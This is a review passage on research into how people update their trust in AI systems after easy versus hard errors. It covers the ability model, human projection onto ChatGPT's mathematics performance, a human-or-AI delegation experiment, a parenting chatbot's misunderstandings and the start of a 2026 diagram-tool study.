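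An experiment could separate the explanations by independently varying whether an aid's errors fall on easy or hard cases and whether participants learn the right answers. If easy errors reduce trust more than hard ones only when participants don't learn the answers, the cause is that easy errors are easier to notice. If the difference remains when participants know about every error, they must be treating easy errors as worse.

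If participants decide first and see the correct answer afterwards, feedback on hard cases also exposes their own mistakes. They may lose confidence in themselves and think better of the aid by comparison, which would make the aid's errors on hard cases look less damaging for a reason unrelated to how people interpret those errors. Researchers could avoid this by showing the correct answer before the aid's verdict, so that participants only watch the aid succeed or fail. They would need a separate group to establish which cases are hard, because a camouflaged soldier can look obvious once someone has pointed him out.

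Participants should also report how many errors they saw, since they might remember errors on easy cases better even if they noticed every error. The researchers could then ask them to predict how the aid will do on new hard cases. If two groups remember the same number of errors, but the group that saw errors on easy cases expects more failures on the new ones, visibility could not explain the difference.

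## Inferring ability from an easy failure: the mathematics experiment

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, compared how errors on easy and hard school mathematics problems affect people's expectations of ChatGPT. They showed people one of ChatGPT's answers, told them whether it was right so that they did not have to spot errors themselves, and asked how likely ChatGPT was to have solved a different problem. People's expectations fell further when ChatGPT had failed an easy problem than when it had failed a hard one.

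Dreyfuss and Raux had predicted this from the way people judge one another. A pupil who cannot add 7 and 5 probably cannot solve equations, because pupils who can solve equations rarely get such sums wrong. Failing a difficult equation says much less about a pupil's ability, since good pupils fail those too. If people judge machines the same way, a machine that fails an easy task will seem incompetent, a prediction that does not follow from the perfect automation schema alone.

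### The ability model

The ability model treats skill in a domain such as mathematics as a single quantity. Each person or machine (each "agent") has some level of ability, written θ (theta), and each task has some level of difficulty, written δ (delta). The agent's probability of success is p(θ, δ). An observer knows how difficult the tasks are and uses the agent's results to estimate its ability. Dreyfuss and Raux make three assumptions about p:

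1. Greater ability never lowers the chance of success. If θ′ > θ, then p(θ′, δ) ≥ p(θ, δ).
2. Greater difficulty never raises the chance of success. If δ′ > δ, then p(θ, δ) ≥ p(θ, δ′).
3. As tasks get harder, the abler agent's success rate grows relative to the weaker agent's, and so does its failure rate. If θ′ > θ and δ′ > δ, then p(θ′, δ′) / p(θ, δ′) ≥ p(θ′, δ) / p(θ, δ), and the same inequality holds with 1 − p in place of p throughout.

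The last assumption, which statisticians call a monotone likelihood ratio property, makes failure on an easy task strong evidence of low ability. Weak agents sometimes fail easy tasks but able ones almost never do, so an agent that fails one is probably weak. Failure on a hard task is poorer evidence, because able agents often fail hard tasks too. Success is more informative on hard tasks, because nearly every agent solves the easy ones.

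Dreyfuss and Raux prove that an observer who holds this model and updates correctly will expect less of an agent after it fails an easy task than after it fails a hard one, whatever the observer believed beforehand and whatever task comes next. After a success, the observer will expect more if the task was hard than if it was easy.

The model has its origin in item response theory, the statistical method that examiners use to compare pupils who have answered different questions. The Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS), a series of school tests held in many countries, estimates pupils' ability with this formula:

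p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − δ)))

Here a is how sharply a question separates strong pupils from weak ones, and c is the chance that a pupil with almost no ability gets it right, usually by guessing.

Guessing reduces the failure rates of strong and weak pupils by the same proportion, so failing an easy question is as bad a sign as it would be without guessing. But on a four-option question that almost nobody can solve, strong and weak pupils are both right about a quarter of the time, so a correct answer is probably luck. The third assumption therefore fails for successes on extremely hard questions. Dreyfuss and Raux apply it only to tasks between the easiest and the hardest on which ability still makes a difference.

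### What one result reveals

A simplified version of the formula, with no guessing and a = 1, shows how large the effect can be:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

Suppose an observer thinks an agent is equally likely to have high ability (θ = 2) or low ability (θ = 0). On an easy task (δ = −2), the high-ability agent fails 1.8% of the time and the low-ability agent 11.9% of the time. If the agent fails, the probability that it has high ability is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.119), or about 13%. On a hard task (δ = 2), the two failure rates are 50% and 88%, and the same calculation gives 36%.

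The observer can then predict how the agent will do on another hard task or on a medium task (δ = 0), which the high-ability agent solves 88% of the time and the low-ability agent 50%.

| Result seen | Chance of high ability | Expected success on a medium task | Expected success on another hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 69% | 31% |
| Failed an easy task | 13% | 55% | 17% |
| Failed a hard task | 36% | 64% | 26% |
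| Solved an easy task | 53% | 70% | 32% |
| Solved a hard task | 81% | 81% | 43% |

After an easy failure, the observer expects the agent to solve only 17% of hard tasks, even though the agent hasn't failed a hard task yet. If people in the 2006 experiments thought of target detection as a single ability, this would explain why an aid's misses on easy trials made them disagree with it more on difficult ones.

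Solving an easy task, on the other hand, barely changes people's estimates of ability. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) found a similar contrast when they modelled how people change their beliefs about an AI's answer to one question after seeing its answer to another. For example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to change people's beliefs about the AI's answer to a complex chemistry question, while a wrong answer was more likely to. A correct answer about a television sitcom had no effect on beliefs about basic arithmetic, which fits the idea that people infer ability only within a domain. These are a model's predictions for selected pairs of questions, and Vafa and colleagues warn that such patterns do not hold universally.

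### Human projection

To apply the ability model to an AI system, people need to know which tasks the system finds difficult. They usually know this only for other people. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that they use human difficulty as a starting point:

perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × AI difficulty

The weight λ (lambda) runs from 0 to 1 and measures human projection, the assumption that whatever is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for an AI. At λ = 0 a person correctly perceives how hard tasks are for the AI, and at λ = 1 they see only how hard the tasks are for people.

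Suppose that counting the letters in a word is easy for people (δ = −2) but hard for an AI (δ = 2). The AI gets the count wrong, and the observer starts with the same two possible abilities as before. With full projection, the observer puts the chance of high ability at 13%. With λ = 0.5, the perceived difficulty is 0 and the chance is 19%. An observer who knows that the task is hard for the AI puts the chance at 36%.

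Dreyfuss and Raux also propose an explanation for λ. A person first guesses that a task is about as hard for the AI as for people, then receives some unreliable information about how hard it is for the AI. The less reliable the information is relative to the guess, the more weight the guess deserves and the higher λ is. If the two are equally uncertain, λ is 0.5. If the typical error in the information is twice that in the guess, λ is 0.8. Projection is therefore a reasonable response to knowing little about a system, and better information should reduce it.

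The inference fails if the AI's errors are unrelated to how hard people find a task, because an easy failure is then no stronger evidence of low ability than a hard one. Suppose that an AI is equally likely to be a good system that fails 10% of all tasks or a poor one that fails 30%, and that neither does better on tasks people find easy. A failure lowers the chance that it is the good system from 50% to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 25%, and lowers its expected success rate from 80% to 75%, whether it failed at counting letters or at calculus.

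### What ChatGPT found difficult

Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS tests for fourth grade, eighth grade and the last year of secondary school. They measured how difficult each problem was for people by the share of wrong answers, using 18,360 answers from 1,342 adults recruited online. Difficulty averaged 30% and ranged from 0% to 94%. People did worse than guessing on the hardest problem because the test writers deliberately included plausible wrong answers.

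In August 2023 the researchers gave the same problems to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, a model since overtaken by newer ones. ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the human participants. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, a pattern that none of the human participants showed. It is unlikely to have simply memorised the answers, because many of the problems were not available online.

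ChatGPT's success rate fell by about 0.1 percentage points for each additional point of human difficulty. The standard error was about as large as the estimate, so the result is consistent with either no relationship or a weak one. ChatGPT attempted each problem only once, which would make a weak relationship harder to detect.

### What people expected

In December 2023, Dreyfuss and Raux asked 222 people to predict whether a randomly chosen human participant had solved a set of problems, and 911 others to predict whether ChatGPT had. Neither group's instructions mentioned the other kind of test-taker or used the word "difficulty". For each of ten problems, people gave their own answer and then stated the percentage chance that the participant or ChatGPT had solved it. They earned money for correct answers and for accurate predictions.

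| | Easiest problems | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| People's actual success rate | 95% | 21% |
| Predicted success rate for a person | about 85% | about 30% |
| ChatGPT's actual success rate | about 80% | about 80% |
| Predicted success rate for ChatGPT | about 90% | about 65% |

For each additional point of human difficulty, predicted success fell by 0.66 percentage points for a person and 0.32 for ChatGPT. On average, people predicted that ChatGPT would succeed 80% of the time, close to the actual 82%. But they could barely predict which problems it would fail. Their predictions explained only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results, compared with 39% of the variation in people's results.

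The slope for ChatGPT was half as steep. People may have projected only half of human difficulty onto it. But they also thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics than people are, and the ability model predicts a flatter slope for a more able agent. In the worked example, the low-ability agent's success rate falls by 76 points between the easy and the hard task, while the high-ability agent's falls by only 48. People may also have had a different idea of how ability and difficulty combine in an AI. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

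To examine the role of perceived ability, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the most optimistic tenth of the human-prediction group. Their predictions closely resembled the average person's predictions about ChatGPT, in both level and slope. This suggests that people judged ChatGPT much as they would judge a talented human. But this subgroup was only about 22 of the 222 people, and people who give high numbers throughout have little room to distinguish easy problems from hard ones.

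Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people identical records of successes and failures, attributed to an AI, a human forecaster or a random device. Higher success rates raised people's expectations most when the record was attributed to a human. The experiment does not test projection, because it varied how often the forecaster had been right but not how difficult the cases were. It does suggest that people draw weaker conclusions about ability from an AI's record than from a person's.

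The people who predicted ChatGPT's answers also had little experience of it. Almost all had heard of such systems, but fewer than a quarter had ever used one. The researchers showed them ChatGPT writing a cover letter, explaining wormholes and attempting a logic puzzle, but no school mathematics. They therefore had little to go on except how hard they had found the problems when they tried to solve them just beforehand. More experienced users might be less inclined to project their own sense of difficulty onto ChatGPT.

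### How one answer changed expectations

The last part of the experiment tested how people learn from a single result. Each person first saw one of ten very hard problems, tried to solve it, and predicted whether ChatGPT or the human participant had solved it. They then saw ChatGPT's or the participant's answer to a different problem, and whether that answer was correct. This second problem came from either the easiest or the hardest tenth. Finally, they made a new prediction about the first problem.

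In the ChatGPT group, 220 people saw an easy failure, 224 a hard failure, 192 an easy success and 194 a hard success. The group judging a person was much smaller, with 231 people across the same four conditions.

The results matched the ability model for both humans and ChatGPT. Failing a hard problem lowered expectations less than failing an easy one, and solving a hard problem raised them more than solving an easy one. For both, difficulty had a larger effect after successes than after failures.

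In the public plan for the experiment, *Human learning about AI performance*, Raux (2023) set out the four conditions and predicted the direction of both effects before data collection began. Dreyfuss and Raux therefore could not have chosen these predictions after seeing the data.

The easy failure lowered people's expectations for another hard problem more than the hard failure did, which is good evidence that they were drawing a conclusion about ChatGPT's general ability. If they had simply expected it to do equally well on similar problems, the hard failure would have lowered their expectations more, because a failure on one hard problem seems more relevant to another than a failure at basic arithmetic does. The visibility of errors cannot explain the result either, since everyone saw exactly one answer and learned whether it was right.

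After ChatGPT solves a hard problem, someone might expect it to solve another because it is very able, or just because it has already solved a similar one. This may partly explain why difficulty had a larger effect after successes than after failures. The ability model doesn't determine which effect should be larger, because that depends on the range of abilities people consider possible. In the worked example, difficulty makes a difference of 11 percentage points after a success and 9 after a failure.

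People who judged ChatGPT saw a screenshot of its full output, because some of its failures were otherwise hard to believe. This could have exaggerated the effect of easy failures, since a confident but absurd explanation of a simple sum might lower expectations more than knowing only that the answer was wrong. But people who judged a human participant saw no such output, and the effect went in the same direction.

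The experiment measured changes in expectations only for hard problems. According to Raux's plan, this was because expectations for easy problems were already above 90%, which left little room for a success to raise them, and because fewer conditions would allow larger groups. The experiment therefore shows that an easy failure lowers expectations for hard problems, but not how a failure of either kind changes expectations for easy ones. It also covers only a single answer, whereas users of a real system see many.

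### Expecting too much after a hard success

The reasoning that leads people to judge an AI harshly for failing an easy task also leads them to overrate it for succeeding at a hard one. Someone who watches an AI solve a calculus problem will conclude that it has high ability and can be trusted with anything easier. That conclusion is usually safe for a person but not for a system like the 2023 version of ChatGPT, which failed arithmetic problems about as often as calculus problems.

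In an interview for *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (Zaino, 2025), Raux said that projection leads people to "overreact to both hard successes and easy mistakes". The experiment supports a slightly weaker claim. ChatGPT's results were unrelated to human difficulty, so a hard success should have raised expectations no more than an easy one did. But this doesn't show whether people overreacted to the hard success or underreacted to the easy one, and the same is true of failures. To settle this, the researchers would need to know how uncertain each person initially was about ChatGPT's overall accuracy, since someone already sure of it should hardly react to one answer.

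Overreacting to a result does not always make people's beliefs less accurate. People initially gave ChatGPT about a 65% chance of solving the hardest problems, but it solved about 80% of them. Seeing it solve a hard problem would usually have moved their expectations for those problems closer to the truth, while seeing it fail an easy one would have moved them further away.

Success on a hard problem is more dangerous when people then use the system for easy tasks. They already overestimated ChatGPT on the easiest problems, putting its accuracy at about 90%, and seeing it solve a hard one would give them another reason not to check its answers. The ability model predicts this, but the experiment measured changes in expectations only on hard problems, so it did not test the prediction.

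### When an easy failure is a valid warning

Whether an easy failure deserves more weight than a hard one depends on how good and bad systems differ. It does if good systems avoid easy errors even more reliably than they avoid hard ones, compared with bad systems. In symbols, the easy failure is the stronger warning when

(good system's failure rate on easy tasks) / (bad system's failure rate on easy tasks) < (good system's failure rate on hard tasks) / (bad system's failure rate on hard tasks)

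In the worked example, these ratios are 0.15 and 0.57. For the AI whose errors are unrelated to human difficulty, both are 0.33.

This can vary a lot between real systems. Dreyfuss and Raux gave the same mathematics problems to GPT-4 and to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and fitted a straight line to each system's results. On a problem that everyone solves, the fitted failure rates are 2% for GPT-4, 15% for ChatGPT and 26% for Bard. On a problem that 80% of people fail, they are about 10%, 23% and 50%.

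Suppose a person is using either GPT-4 or ChatGPT, with equal probability, and sees it fail. The chance that it is GPT-4 is 12% if the problem was easy and 30% if it was hard. The easy failure is therefore the stronger sign of the weaker system, as the ability model predicts, even though how hard people find a problem is a very weak predictor of whether either system will fail it. If the choice is between ChatGPT and Bard, the chance that it is ChatGPT, the better system, is 37% after an easy failure and 32% after a hard one, so the hard failure is a slightly stronger sign of the weaker system. These numbers are rough, because the published slopes are rounded and the lines fit the results loosely. But they show that an easy failure can be informative even when a system fails easy and hard problems at similar rates, because the inference depends on how that system compares with the others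 it might have been.

Projection can also be fairly accurate, as it was for Bard. Bard's success rate fell by about 0.3 percentage points for each point of human difficulty, nearly the same drop that people expected of ChatGPT. People who applied those expectations to Bard would have been too optimistic overall, but roughly right about how much worse it did on harder problems.

Random slips are one reason a good system might fail easy tasks. Suppose both agents in the worked example also make careless errors on 10% of the tasks they would otherwise solve. The chance that an agent has high ability is then 36% after it fails an easy task and 38% after it fails a hard one, so the difference almost disappears. Human experts make slips too, but people usually recognise them as slips and don't conclude that an accountant who mistypes a digit cannot do accounts. Asking a system the same easy question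 several times, or in different words, would help a user tell a slip from a lack of ability.

A failure on an easy task is also a warning about similar tasks, even if it reveals nothing about general ability. A user who sees an AI miscount the letters in a word has good reason to check its next count. But the miscount alone doesn't justify concluding that the AI will also be bad at calculus. That conclusion requires evidence that the same systems tend to fail at both.

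Dreyfuss and Raux point out that the inference can also go wrong with people. A listener may take a foreign speaker's basic grammatical mistakes as a sign of low intelligence or little education, which they might be in a native speaker. But the grammar is easy only for people who grew up with the language.

Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection irrational. People who know little about a system need some initial basis for judging it, and human difficulty may be a sensible one, particularly since developers train many AI systems on human data. People could instead ignore human difficulty and learn separately how well the system does each kind of task. This avoids false conclusions about ability, but it takes far more observations, and a user might give up on a useful system before collecting them. The ability model lets people learn from a few results, and how often it misleads them depends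 on how closely the system's failures follow human difficulty.

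## From belief to use: a delegation experiment and a parenting chatbot

The mathematics experiment measured what people expected of ChatGPT after seeing one answer, but not whether they would use it. Two further experiments in *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) measured choices. In one, people repeatedly gave mathematics problems to either a human or an AI and learned the results. In the other, parents watched a chatbot misunderstand questions and then chose whether to receive a link to it.

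### Why assuming a single ability leads to all or nothing

Suppose a manager has two kinds of task, one that people find easy and one they find hard, and can give each kind to workers or to an AI. She knows how well people do on both, but sees the AI's results only on the tasks she gives it. If the AI is better on the hard tasks and people are better on the easy ones, she should split the work that way. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that she will never settle on that split if she holds the ability model and fully projects human difficulty onto the AI.

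The success rates in their experiment show why. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Suppose the manager gives the AI only the hard problems. She sees it solve 66% of them and concludes that it is much more able than people. Under the simplified formula for ability and difficulty, with human ability set at θ = 0, the human success rates imply difficulties of about −1.3 for the easy problems and 1.2 for the hard ones. To solve 66% of the hard problems, the AI would need an ability of about 1.9, which would also let it solve 96% of the easy ones, so she gives it the easy problems too.

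She now sees the AI solve only 66% of the easy problems, but she can adjust only a single estimate of its ability. The estimate that best fits a 66% success rate on both kinds of problem is about 0.9, which predicts 90% on the easy problems and 42% on the hard ones. Both predictions are wrong, but both are above the human success rates, so she keeps using the AI for everything. More feedback makes her more certain of this estimate. To find the mistake, she would have to keep a separate score for each kind of problem.

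Economists call such a resting point a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The manager's choice is the best one given her belief, and her belief is the one her model allows that best fits the results of that choice. With this formula, full adoption (using the AI for both kinds of task) is an equilibrium if the AI's two success rates add up to more than the human ones. Here the AI's rates add up to 132 points and the human rates to 101.

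The same reasoning can lead her to reject a useful AI. If an AI solved 60% of the hard problems but only 30% of the easy ones, its total would be 90 points, and she would conclude that it was less able than people. She would stop using it altogether, although it solves more than twice as many hard problems as people do. She would then see no more of its results, so nothing would change her mind. Using no AI is therefore always an equilibrium, however good the AI is.

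Dreyfuss and Raux also consider an AI that improves over time. A manager who judges each kind of task separately starts using the AI once it outperforms people on one kind. A manager who assumes that tasks hard for people are also hard for the AI starts later, and then usually hands over both kinds of task while people are still better at one of them.

### Sixty choices between a human and an AI

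The delegation experiment took place online in August 2024. Participants saw 60 school mathematics problems in random order, 30 easy ones with a blue border and 30 hard ones with a green border. They gave each problem to a randomly chosen person or to the AI, then learned whether their pick had solved it, but not how the other option would have done. They earned three cents for each success.

At the end, participants decided whether they or the AI would solve 20 more problems, ten of each kind, for a larger reward. The AI's answers came from ChatGPT. The researchers chose the problems so that the AI would be right equally often on both kinds, and set the success rates so that participants would be tempted to give the AI every problem, even though doing so would be a mistake.

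Dreyfuss and Raux presented the AI in two ways. One group met "Morgan", which had a humanlike logo and typed out its sample answers, and the instructions described what Morgan did in the active voice. The other group saw an unnamed "black box", with instructions that used the passive voice and avoided any comparison with a person. They assumed that people would project human difficulty less onto the black box, and so predicted that fewer people would use it for everything.

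| Final choice | Expected correct answers out of 20 | Humanlike AI | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for hard problems, people for easy ones | 14.4 | 55% | 73% |
| AI for all problems | 13.2 | 34% | 15% |
| People for all problems, or AI for easy ones only | 10.1 or 8.9 | 11% | 12% |

Full adoption was a small mistake that lowered scores by an average of 1.2 correct answers out of 20. More than half the participants chose the best split even when the AI was humanlike, so most did not behave like the manager in the proof. The proof describes someone who projects completely, and Dreyfuss and Raux tested only whether a humanlike presentation makes such people more common.

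### How strong the evidence is

The groups were small. The paper gives their sizes as 59 for the humanlike AI and 58 for the black box, but its table of participants' backgrounds reverses them. Only the table's sizes fit the reported percentages, because no whole number of people out of 59 rounds to 55%. Using the table's sizes, 20 of 58 people used the humanlike AI for everything, compared with 9 of 59 for the black box (p = .016). The difference is 19 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 35.

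The result for the best split is weaker, at 32 people against 43 (p = .046). If one fewer person in the black-box group had chosen it, the p-value would have been about .07.

Dreyfuss and Raux first ran the experiment with a larger sample, with 150 people in the humanlike group and 159 in the black-box group. Here too, full adoption was less common with the black box, as they had predicted, but the black box did not lead more people to choose the best split. Many participants had misjudged which colour of problem was harder for people, probably because nobody had asked them to solve any. Dreyfuss and Raux therefore repeated the experiment with the problems labelled "grade school" and "high school" level, which produced the results in the table.

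That was a reasonable correction, but they made it after seeing a disappointing result. The drop in full adoption appeared in both samples, so it is fairly credible. The improvement in people's final choices appeared only in the smaller sample, so it needs another test.

It is also unclear whether the black box worked by reducing projection. It made people think less of the AI from the start. Before the 60 problems, they expected the black box to solve 75% of the easy ones, compared with 89% for Morgan. The difference in full adoption remained when the researchers adjusted for these initial expectations. But the two groups still disagreed at the end, which the adjustment did not cover:

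| Judged success rate after 60 problems | Humanlike AI | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| AI on easy problems | 71% | 61% |
| People on easy problems | 72% | 69% |
| AI on hard problems | 70% | 65% |
| People on hard problems | 48% | 42% |

People in the humanlike group thought that Morgan and a human were about equally good at the easy problems, so they would have expected to lose almost nothing by using Morgan for everything. People in the black-box group thought humans were eight points better. The groups could therefore have chosen differently because the humanlike group had a higher opinion of its AI overall, even if both groups generalised from one kind of problem to the other in the same way.

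On average, the humanlike group had also learned that Morgan did about equally well on both kinds. Someone with the manager's beliefs would have estimated Morgan's success rates at 90% and 42%. Some individuals may have reasoned like the manager, but there is little sign of this in the averages.

Dreyfuss and Raux have some evidence that the black box changed how people generalised. In the larger sample, people who expected more of Morgan on easy problems also tended to expect more of it on hard ones, by about 0.45 points for each extra point at the start of the experiment and 0.26 at the end. For the black box, the figures were 0.15 and 0.07. Less projection should produce a weaker link of this kind. But at the start, people expected the black box to do 12 points worse on hard problems than on easy ones, and Morgan only 10 points worse. If the black box had reduced projection, its gap should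 have been smaller than Morgan's, unless people's higher opinion of Morgan had already narrowed Morgan's gap.

### Easy failures that did not put people off

The experiment also bears on the main claim about easy errors, although the researchers did not design it to test that claim. The AI failed a third of the easy problems, and people who worked with Morgan saw an average of nearly five such failures. At the end, 89% of them still chose it for the hard problems, as did 88% of the black-box group, so seeing it fail easy problems does not seem to have convinced most of them that it was incompetent.

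This is very different from the 2006 experiments, in which people whose aid made easy errors disagreed with it more on difficult trials. Here, participants had plenty of evidence about the hard problems. The Morgan group gave the AI an average of 22 or 23 of the 30 hard problems and saw it solve about two-thirds of them. The coloured borders also showed them whether each problem was easy or hard. An easy failure probably matters most when people have little direct evidence about hard cases. The experiment had no comparison group whose AI failed only hard problems, so easy failures may still have had a smaller effect.

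### A chatbot that answers the wrong question

The other experiment used Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData.org, a website about pregnancy and parenting founded by the economist Emily Oster. Dewey has a library of questions and short answers that the website's staff have checked. When a parent types a question, Dewey scores its similarity to every question in the library and displays the answer to the closest match if the score is high enough. So when Dewey fails, it usually gives a sound answer to a question the parent did not ask.

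Some of these misunderstandings are stranger than others. One parent asked which car seat was best, and Dewey explained that the safest place to install one is the back seat. Another asked the same question in slightly different words and got advice on choosing a brand of baby food. Neither reply answered the question, but a person might conceivably have made the first mistake, while the second is baffling.

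Dreyfuss and Raux call this difference reasonableness, which they define as how similar people think a wrong answer is to the nearest useful one. They predicted that parents would think worse of Dewey after less reasonable misunderstandings than after more reasonable ones, even if the resulting answers were equally useless.

### Building pairs of equally useless answers

The researchers started with about 30,000 real exchanges between parents and Dewey. They read about 2,200 of them, noting what each parent wanted to know and whether Dewey had misunderstood. This gave them around 40 pairs of exchanges in which both parents asked essentially the same question and got a wrong answer.

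The researchers then had about 35 parents rate the reasonableness of each exchange by estimating the chance that "a reasonable human would misunderstand" the question in the same way. No rater saw both halves of a pair, so raters could not compare the two directly. A separate group, about 26 parents per exchange, rated how useful each answer was from 1 to 5. The researchers kept five pairs whose answers had the same median usefulness but clearly different reasonableness.

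| What the parent asked | Topic of the less reasonable answer | Topic of the more reasonable answer | Median reasonableness | Mean usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which car seat is best? | Baby food brands | Where to install a car seat | 0.5% and 13% | 1.24 and 1.41 |
| Is chicken salad safe in pregnancy? | Chicken liver | Salad greens | 3% and 23% | 2.12 and 2.69 |
| Does COVID in pregnancy harm the baby? | Births at 37 weeks | COVID and fertility | 6% and 19% | 1.65 and 1.79 |
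| My baby has COVID. Will it be OK? | Vaccines for infants | COVID during pregnancy | 10% and 20% | 1.76 and 2.00 |
| How soon after a birth can you get pregnant again? | Timing of ovulation | When to resume sex | 12% and 24.5% | 2.15 and 2.53 |

The typical rater thought a sensible person would make even the best of the "reasonable" misunderstandings only about a quarter of the time, so the experiment compared strange errors with very strange ones.

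The more reasonable answer in each of the five pairs was also slightly less useless, with a mean usefulness rating 0.3 points higher on average. This is understandable, because a parent shopping for a car seat might well want to know where to install it. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with so few raters a real difference could easily go undetected. The results hardly changed when Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for usefulness, but an adjustment based on only ten answers cannot fully separate reasonableness from usefulness when the two rise together.

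### What the parents did next

The main experiment had 905 participants in the United States who had children, were expecting one or were trying to conceive. Everyone first saw the same three useful answers, including one about cycling during pregnancy. They then saw two failures from different pairs, with 451 people seeing the more reasonable version of each and 454 seeing the less reasonable version. After each exchange, participants estimated the chance that Dewey would answer a random parenting question correctly and rated their trust in it from 1 to 7.

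Both kinds of failure lowered people's opinion of Dewey, but after unreasonable failures the drop in judged accuracy was 80% larger and the drop in trust was 75% larger. People who had seen a single unreasonable failure put Dewey's accuracy about 14 percentage points lower than people who had seen a single reasonable one, and rated their trust about three-quarters of a point lower.

Participants then chose between a link to Dewey and a link to a collection of more than 500 parenting articles. Forty-nine percent of those who had seen the reasonable errors chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen the unreasonable ones (p = .005). This was a real choice between two free sources of help, and the groups were large enough to measure it reasonably well. But everyone saw two failures, so the experiment cannot show how many people would have chosen Dewey if it had not failed.

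The researchers also checked whether participants used Dewey over the following three weeks, by matching their internet addresses to its records. In the reasonable-error group, 3.3% (about 15 people) had asked it at least one question, compared with 1.3% (about 6 people) in the other group (p = .045). A seventh user in the other group would have raised the p-value to about .08. The matching would also have missed anyone who took the survey at home and opened Dewey on a phone network. The result is consistent with the choice of link, but adds little evidence.

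The public record of the plan most strongly supports the result for the link. In the 29 July 2024 version of *Human assessment of chatbot misunderstandings*, Raux (2024) named willingness to use the chatbot as the only primary outcome and planned for 50 to 150 people per group. By 24 August, Raux had increased the group size to 450 to 500, required the paired answers to be equally useful, and added judged accuracy and trust as primary outcomes.

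The main experiment ran in August, so some of these changes may have come after it began. If the researchers had enlarged the groups because early results looked promising, the p-values would be too low. But the first plan already tied the group size to how much the pairs differed in reasonableness, which is a legitimate reason to change it. The central prediction, that fewer people would want to use the chatbot after unreasonable errors, was the same in both versions of the plan.

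Raux also planned to check whether people who had seen unreasonable errors would use Dewey more cautiously, for example by starting with test questions. But the website kept users' questions confidential, so Raux could not distinguish users who fully trusted Dewey from those who were only trying it out.

### Unreasonable errors and easy errors

An easy error is a wrong answer on an easy task, however close the answer is. A pupil who says that 7 + 5 is 13 and one who says that it is 4,000 have both made an easy error, but the second answer is much more unreasonable. An answer can also be unreasonable on a hard problem, where even a good pupil might have failed.

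In the chatbot experiment, both answers in a pair responded to much the same question. Any parent can see that someone asking about the best car seat wants a recommendation, so the baby-food answer and the back-seat answer were both errors on an easy question. The experiment compared two sets of such errors with each other, not with errors on hard questions, and people still reacted more strongly to the set with the stranger answers.

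Dreyfuss and Raux treat easy errors and unreasonable errors as versions of the same idea, because both depend on how likely a person would be to make the mistake. For an easy error, this means how few people would fail the task at all, and for an unreasonable one, how few would fail it in that particular way. The chatbot experiment is therefore good evidence that people judge an AI's errors by human standards, and indirect evidence about easy errors.

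Some of the difference between the groups may also come simply from how many failures people noticed, as in the laptop and jacket experiment. Nobody told the main participants which answers had failed, and the survey took them only about five minutes. A parent who reads quickly might accept advice about installing a car seat as a slightly unhelpful reply, but could hardly miss that an answer about baby food is wrong. The researchers knew about this problem, because they warned the parents who rated usefulness that some answers "may appear useful at a glance". Asking the main participants to rate each answer's usefulness themselves, or telling them that Dewey had misunderstood, would have settled this.

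### Whether the parents were wrong

Dreyfuss and Raux argue that Dewey's unreasonable errors were weak evidence that it was a bad chatbot. Dewey always displays the closest match by its own measure of similarity, which differs from a person's. By Dewey's measure, the baby-food answer was the best available. Dreyfuss and Raux also report that parents rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so it was a good chatbot that sometimes failed in strange ways.

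But the participants did not know this, and had to infer what kind of chatbot Dewey was from five answers. Suppose, as before, that Dewey is equally likely to be a good system that fails 10% of the time or a poor one that fails 30%. If strange errors make up the same share of both systems' failures, an error's strangeness doesn't help tell the systems apart. But if one in ten of the good system's failures is strange, compared with half of the poor one's, a strange error lowers the chance that Dewey is the good system from 50% to 6%, while a more reasonable error lowers it only to 38%.

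The parents' inference was sound if real chatbots resemble the second case, but the experiment did not test whether they do. There is some reason to think so. The researchers found that Dewey's similarity score correlates with other measures of how alike two texts are, so a chatbot that is better at matching questions should make fewer wild mistakes as well as fewer mistakes overall. Dewey's high accuracy shows that a good system can make strange errors, but not that good systems make them as often as bad ones.

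The experiment also gave participants an unrepresentative sample, since two of the five answers they saw were failures. Anyone who assumed the sample was typical would have underestimated Dewey, even with perfect reasoning. The unreasonable errors probably pushed people's estimates further from the truth, but this alone does not make their reasoning faulty. Choosing the articles did not necessarily leave them worse off either, because the articles were free, of good quality, and from the same website.

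The parents' reaction is harder to defend if the aim is to avoid harm. An answer about baby food won't lead anyone to buy the wrong car seat. The more reasonable answer to the parent whose baby had COVID was about infection during pregnancy, and it described the risks as "quite low". A worried parent could easily take that as reassurance about a sick infant.

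## The 2026 diagram experiment: no clear effect on willingness to pay

In the experiments with mathematics problems and the parenting chatbot, people thought worse of an AI after it failed in ways that a person rarely would. Anthis and colleagues predicted that errors on tasks people find easy would also reduce what people would pay to use an AI tool, but they found no clear difference. Their study of 577 adults in the United States was reported in an extended abstract for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction.

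### Ten diagrams with one, three or five errors

Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams of the kind that appear in project plans and slides. Five were straight chains of three to seven boxes. The other five had the same numbers of boxes plus one complication, such as a fork. For each diagram, participants saw a sketch of what the tool should produce and a prompt supposedly written by another person. They guessed whether the tool would succeed, earned 10 cents if they were right, and then saw its output.

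The researchers chose which attempts failed, so that each participant saw one, three or five errors, all on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then saw a summary giving the percentage of errors. With the laptop and jacket classifiers, people who saw easy errors had counted more errors than the others did, but the summary should have prevented that here. Some participants saw the diagrams in roughly increasing order of difficulty and others in decreasing order, so easy errors did not always come last, when they might have had more effect.

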